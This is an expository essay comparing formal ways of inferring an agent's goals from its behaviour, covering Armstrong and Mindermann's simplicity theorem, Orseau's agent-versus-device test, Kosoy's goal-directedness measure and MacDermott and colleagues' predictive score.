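Someone who wants to give her what she prefers should offer cake if the greedy pair is right and fruit if the perverse or sweet-tooth pair is right. With prior weights of 2^-K, the indifferent pair is 2^70 times as probable as the sweet-tooth pair on U. On V, which has the sweet-tooth pair built in, that pair is 2^20 times as probable as the indifferent pair.

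V is contrived, but W need not be. W's basic instruction finds the smallest number in a list, whereas U's finds the largest, and this difference is enough to put the perverse pair ahead of the greedy one. An engineer used to minimising costs might find W more natural than U.

### Why simplicity does not find the right pair

Every policy π has an indifferent, a greedy and a perverse pair, each consisting of a planner and a reward function. The indifferent planner produces π for every reward function and is paired with the reward that is zero everywhere. The greedy planner is paired with the reward that is 1 for whatever π does and 0 otherwise, and the perverse planner is paired with the negative of that reward.

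Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair that fits π. Let (p, R) be that simplest pair. We can extend its shortest program with instructions that apply p to R, which gives π, and then build one of the degenerate pairs from π. The instructions are the same for every policy. If they take 50 bits, each degenerate pair is at most 50 bits more complex than the simplest pair, so a preference for simplicity can favour the true pair by at most 50 bits.

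A similar argument applies to the sign of the reward. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. The pair (−p, −R) then gives the same policy as (p, R), and a short instruction turns either pair into the other. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes someone who wants to be healthy but often makes unhealthy choices from someone who wants to be ill but often makes healthy ones.

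These results require a "reasonable" language, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as one where the instructions add at most c bits to any description, for some c that seems low enough. They concede that the theorem is false in a language that encodes the true pair as "0" and gives all other pairs extremely long encodings. Designing such a language requires already knowing the true pair, so this exception doesn't help anyone find it.

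The margin in favour of the truth is therefore at most c, a constant of the same kind as the machine constant. More behaviour cannot raise it, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the policy. The margin against the truth could be far larger. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a pair matching our judgements about a person must specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. If such details take a million bits beyond the policy itself, no ordinary change of machine would put the true pair first. But the larger margin is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person.

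An assistant that is mistaken about the reward can incur a large loss. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that, for any policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. An assistant that tosses a coin to choose between cake and fruit loses exactly half the maximum, and no other policy guarantees a smaller loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need what they call normative assumptions, which concern the planner or the reward and which no amount of observation can supply. They think people must share some of these already, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Later work has added information in different ways:

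- *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes the planner by assuming that the agent chooses better actions more often according to a known formula. The behaviour then determines the reward, except in situations that never arise and up to bonuses that the agent receives in one state and on average pays back in the next.
- *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) collects behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known and learns from these examples how to get from behaviour to reward.

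Goals are also hard to infer because behaviour depends on beliefs. The woman might have taken the cake because she thought it was made of fruit. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much of an agent's model of the world can be inferred from its behaviour, and what the agent might do in new circumstances given the remaining uncertainty.

### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues ask whether it is worth attributing a goal to a system. They compare two groups of hypotheses. A device hypothesis gives the system's output as a function of what has happened so far. An agent hypothesis names a goal and assumes that the system takes one of the best actions for it, apart from a certain proportion of mistakes. Let D be the weighted average of the probabilities that the device hypotheses assign to the observed actions, and let A be the same average for the agent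 hypotheses. If both groups are equally likely at the start, Bayes's rule gives a probability of A/(A + D) that the system is an agent.

They tested this on an object moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the object reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which gives 24 situations and 4^24 deterministic rules. As an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons. The table converts their results into bits, −log₂ D and −log₂ A, so the lower number marks the better explanation:

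| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | 29 | 66 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 121 | 104 |
| Heading for one balloon, then changing to another | 93 | 44 |
| Making 100 random moves | 204 | 208 |

These results agree with common sense, but they depend on which goals the experiment includes. The object that turns at walls might be an agent whose goal is to avoid walls, but no agent hypothesis in the experiment includes that goal. The path that changes direction scores 44 bits only because Orseau and colleagues allowed an agent to change its goal in that case. An agent with a fixed goal scores 133 bits, and the device explanation is better by 40 bits.

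With fixed lists of rules and goals, observing more behaviour can make the margin between the device and agent hypotheses arbitrarily large. Once the rule for running in circles is clear from the behaviour, further circles add very few bits to the total for the device hypotheses, whereas each step still adds about two bits to the total for the agent hypotheses. After 500 steps, the totals would be about 74 bits for the device hypotheses and 1,000 bits for the agent hypotheses. This gap would outweigh any modest difference in the priors, but it could not make up for a goal that is missing from the list.

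If the devices instead include every program, weighted by the Solomonoff prior, some of them work out the best action for a goal and then take it. If the planning program has b bits, every agent hypothesis also appears among the devices with at least 2^-b of its original weight. D is then at least 2^-b × A, so the odds in favour of an agent cannot exceed 2^b to 1, however long we watch. On a machine with the planner built in, b could be a single bit, and no behaviour could make an agent more than twice as likely as a device.

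Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing the Solomonoff prior with one that also penalizes running time. A device that plans is then penalized for the time its planning takes, so the limit on the odds becomes much weaker. But the agent hypotheses still aren't penalized for planning, which could make everything look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty, in bits, for a goal. They don't explain why the factor should be two, and the choice could decide close cases.

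### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, asks how unlikely it is that a random policy would do as well. *PreDCA*, another writer's summary of her work, gives a simple version. For a policy π and a utility function U, let q be the probability that a randomly drawn policy achieves at least as much utility as π. The policy's score for U is

−log₂ q − K(U).

If policies are drawn from a Solomonoff prior, which favours simpler ones, −log₂ q is Yudkowsky's optimisation power with policies as the outcomes. Subtracting K(U) penalises complicated goals.

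Suppose the shortest program for a go-playing policy has a million bits, winning at go takes 2,000 bits to define, and a random policy plays as well as this one with probability q = 2^-300,000. The score for winning at go is then 298,000 bits. For a reward for doing exactly what the policy does, q is about 2^-1,000,000, but the reward takes about a million bits to describe, so its score is close to zero. A table that does nothing also scores close to zero, since a very short program does as well as the table at any goal.

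The perverse interpretation, that the player's goal is to lose at go, also fails because nearly every random policy would do at least as well, so −log₂ q would be close to zero. Kosoy's measure avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because it is based on the assumption that a system is good at pursuing its goal, which is a normative assumption in their sense. This assumption seems safe for a strong go player but less so for the woman with the sweet tooth, because the measure would probably imply that she wants cake.

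Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, gives a fuller definition that also covers the system's beliefs:

g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)].

Here M is a universal machine whose Solomonoff prior represents the system's beliefs, and the minimum is taken over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π according to U and M. (Strictly, the maximum is a least upper bound.) The Legg–Hutter score evaluates every agent with the same machine, whereas here the machine is part of the explanation and its description length lowers the score. A dogmatic prior can make "always press left" an optimal policy, but that policy still gets a low score because its program is short and g(π) never exceeds K(π) by more than a constant.

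Changing the reference machine changes g by at most a constant, a property Kosoy lists as easily checked. If each complexity can shift by up to 5,000 bits, a score of 298,000 remains at least 288,000. A score can therefore exceed the machine constant, unlike the preference for a true pair over a degenerate one or the odds in favour of an agent under the Solomonoff prior. Watching the system for longer may help us identify its policy, but it cannot raise the score much above K(π).

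A commenter on Kosoy's proposal pointed out that this limit leads to a strange result for powerful optimisers. Consider a program that approximates AIXI by an enormous search. A fast-growing function can specify the size of the search in a few bits, so the program is hardly longer than a description of its goal, and its score may be very low. AIXI itself scores infinity, because no program does as well. Kosoy agreed that the point was important and said she expected this version to be only a toy model. A realistic version would penalise computing time as well as program length.

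Even a high score does not always identify the utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is the AIXI policy for two utility functions, the functions must agree locally up to a change of scale and zero point. Commenters found this was false. One can change the utility of everything that follows an action the policy never takes, and the policy remains optimal. Another counterexample uses two utility functions that both increase with the number of times one observation repeats at the start, but along different curves. The commenter built an artificial universal machine whose prior makes the same simple policy optimal for both. Kosoy thinks another version of the conjecture might be true.

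### Predictive fit without description length

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid universal machines. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it optimises a utility function U than by guessing at random. To allow for different levels of skill, they consider the most random policy that achieves each possible level of expected utility. For a single decision, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). If β is 0, the choice is random, and as β grows, the policy approaches the optimum. The score uses whichever β gives the best predictions.

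In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8. The mouse's score is the improvement over guessing, which is 0.19 in natural logarithms, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit. Over a thousand decisions, the scores would be about 280 and 1,000 bits, so the score can grow without limit as the number of decisions increases.

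A reward for doing exactly what the system did would predict any deterministic policy perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues rule out such rewards by restricting which variables the utility can depend on, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese but not which way it moves. This restriction serves the same purpose as the complexity penalty in Kosoy's measure. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their results depend heavily on the choice of variables. For example, measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it produces would not be very informative. If the chosen variables leave out the one a system's goal depends on, its score may be misleadingly low.

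Without a penalty for complexity, another utility function can score higher than the true reward, as one of their experiments shows. They computed optimal policies for a small grid with a cliff and a goal region, then made the goal region larger. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9 in natural units, because more policies do well when the task is easier. The best score they found over a wide class of utility functions stayed between 32 and 36. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted the policies better than the true reward did.

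Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score reflects only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask how we could tell whether a mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese now. They also point out that when two mice compete, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, which a model of a single agent leaves out. The cheese question is hard for description length too, because adding "now" to a goal may take only a few bits, and a change of machine can easily reverse a difference that small. But their conclusion is too broad if it means that every attribution depends on the observer's choices to the same degree, because once we fix the variables, the mouse's score is a fact about its behaviour.

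### Where the definitions disagree

These measures are not equivalent as they stand, even up to a constant. Suppose a mouse makes a thousand separate choices between left and right, the cheese is always on the right, and the mouse always goes right. MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give it 1,000 bits for pursuing cheese. Kosoy's measure gives it a low score, because "always go right" is a very short program. Orseau and colleagues' method, with a Solomonoff prior over devices, never gives odds above 2^b to 1 that the mouse is an agent. With more choices, MacDermott's score keeps growing, while the other two stay bounded.

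The measures also differ in whether they distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues give a mouse that always runs away from cheese the same score for wanting cheese as one that always runs towards it, though they mention that multiplying the score by a sign would separate the two. Kosoy's measure does not credit the fleeing mouse with wanting cheese.

Another definition, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in 2023, counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour to changes in how its environment works. MacDermott and colleagues show that labelling some variables as "mechanisms" changes whether the mouse counts as an agent under this definition, even though the causal model stays essentially the same. The labelling doesn't affect their own score.

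*Math for AI safety* (2026) treats precise definitions of goals and beliefs as still to be found. It describes one tradition that represents a goal as a utility function and another that represents it as a probability distribution, so that learning and acting both minimise quantities built from surprise. Wentworth's theorem similarly translates a utility function into a code. Such translations relate two ways of writing down a goal but don't determine whether a given system has that goal.

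The closest thing to an equivalence problem in this literature concerns variants of Kosoy's measure. One variant uses −log₂ q in place of the length of the shortest program that does as well as π, and another also averages over utility functions and machines instead of taking the best pair. Kosoy notes that the first variant never exceeds either the original or the averaged version by more than a constant, and asks whether all three agree up to a constant. Chaitin proved in 1975 that, for a single string, the length of the shortest program and −log₂ of the total probability agree up to a constant. But q is the probability of a whole set of policies, and a set can be fairly probable even if none of its members has a short program, as with the set of incompressible strings of length 100.
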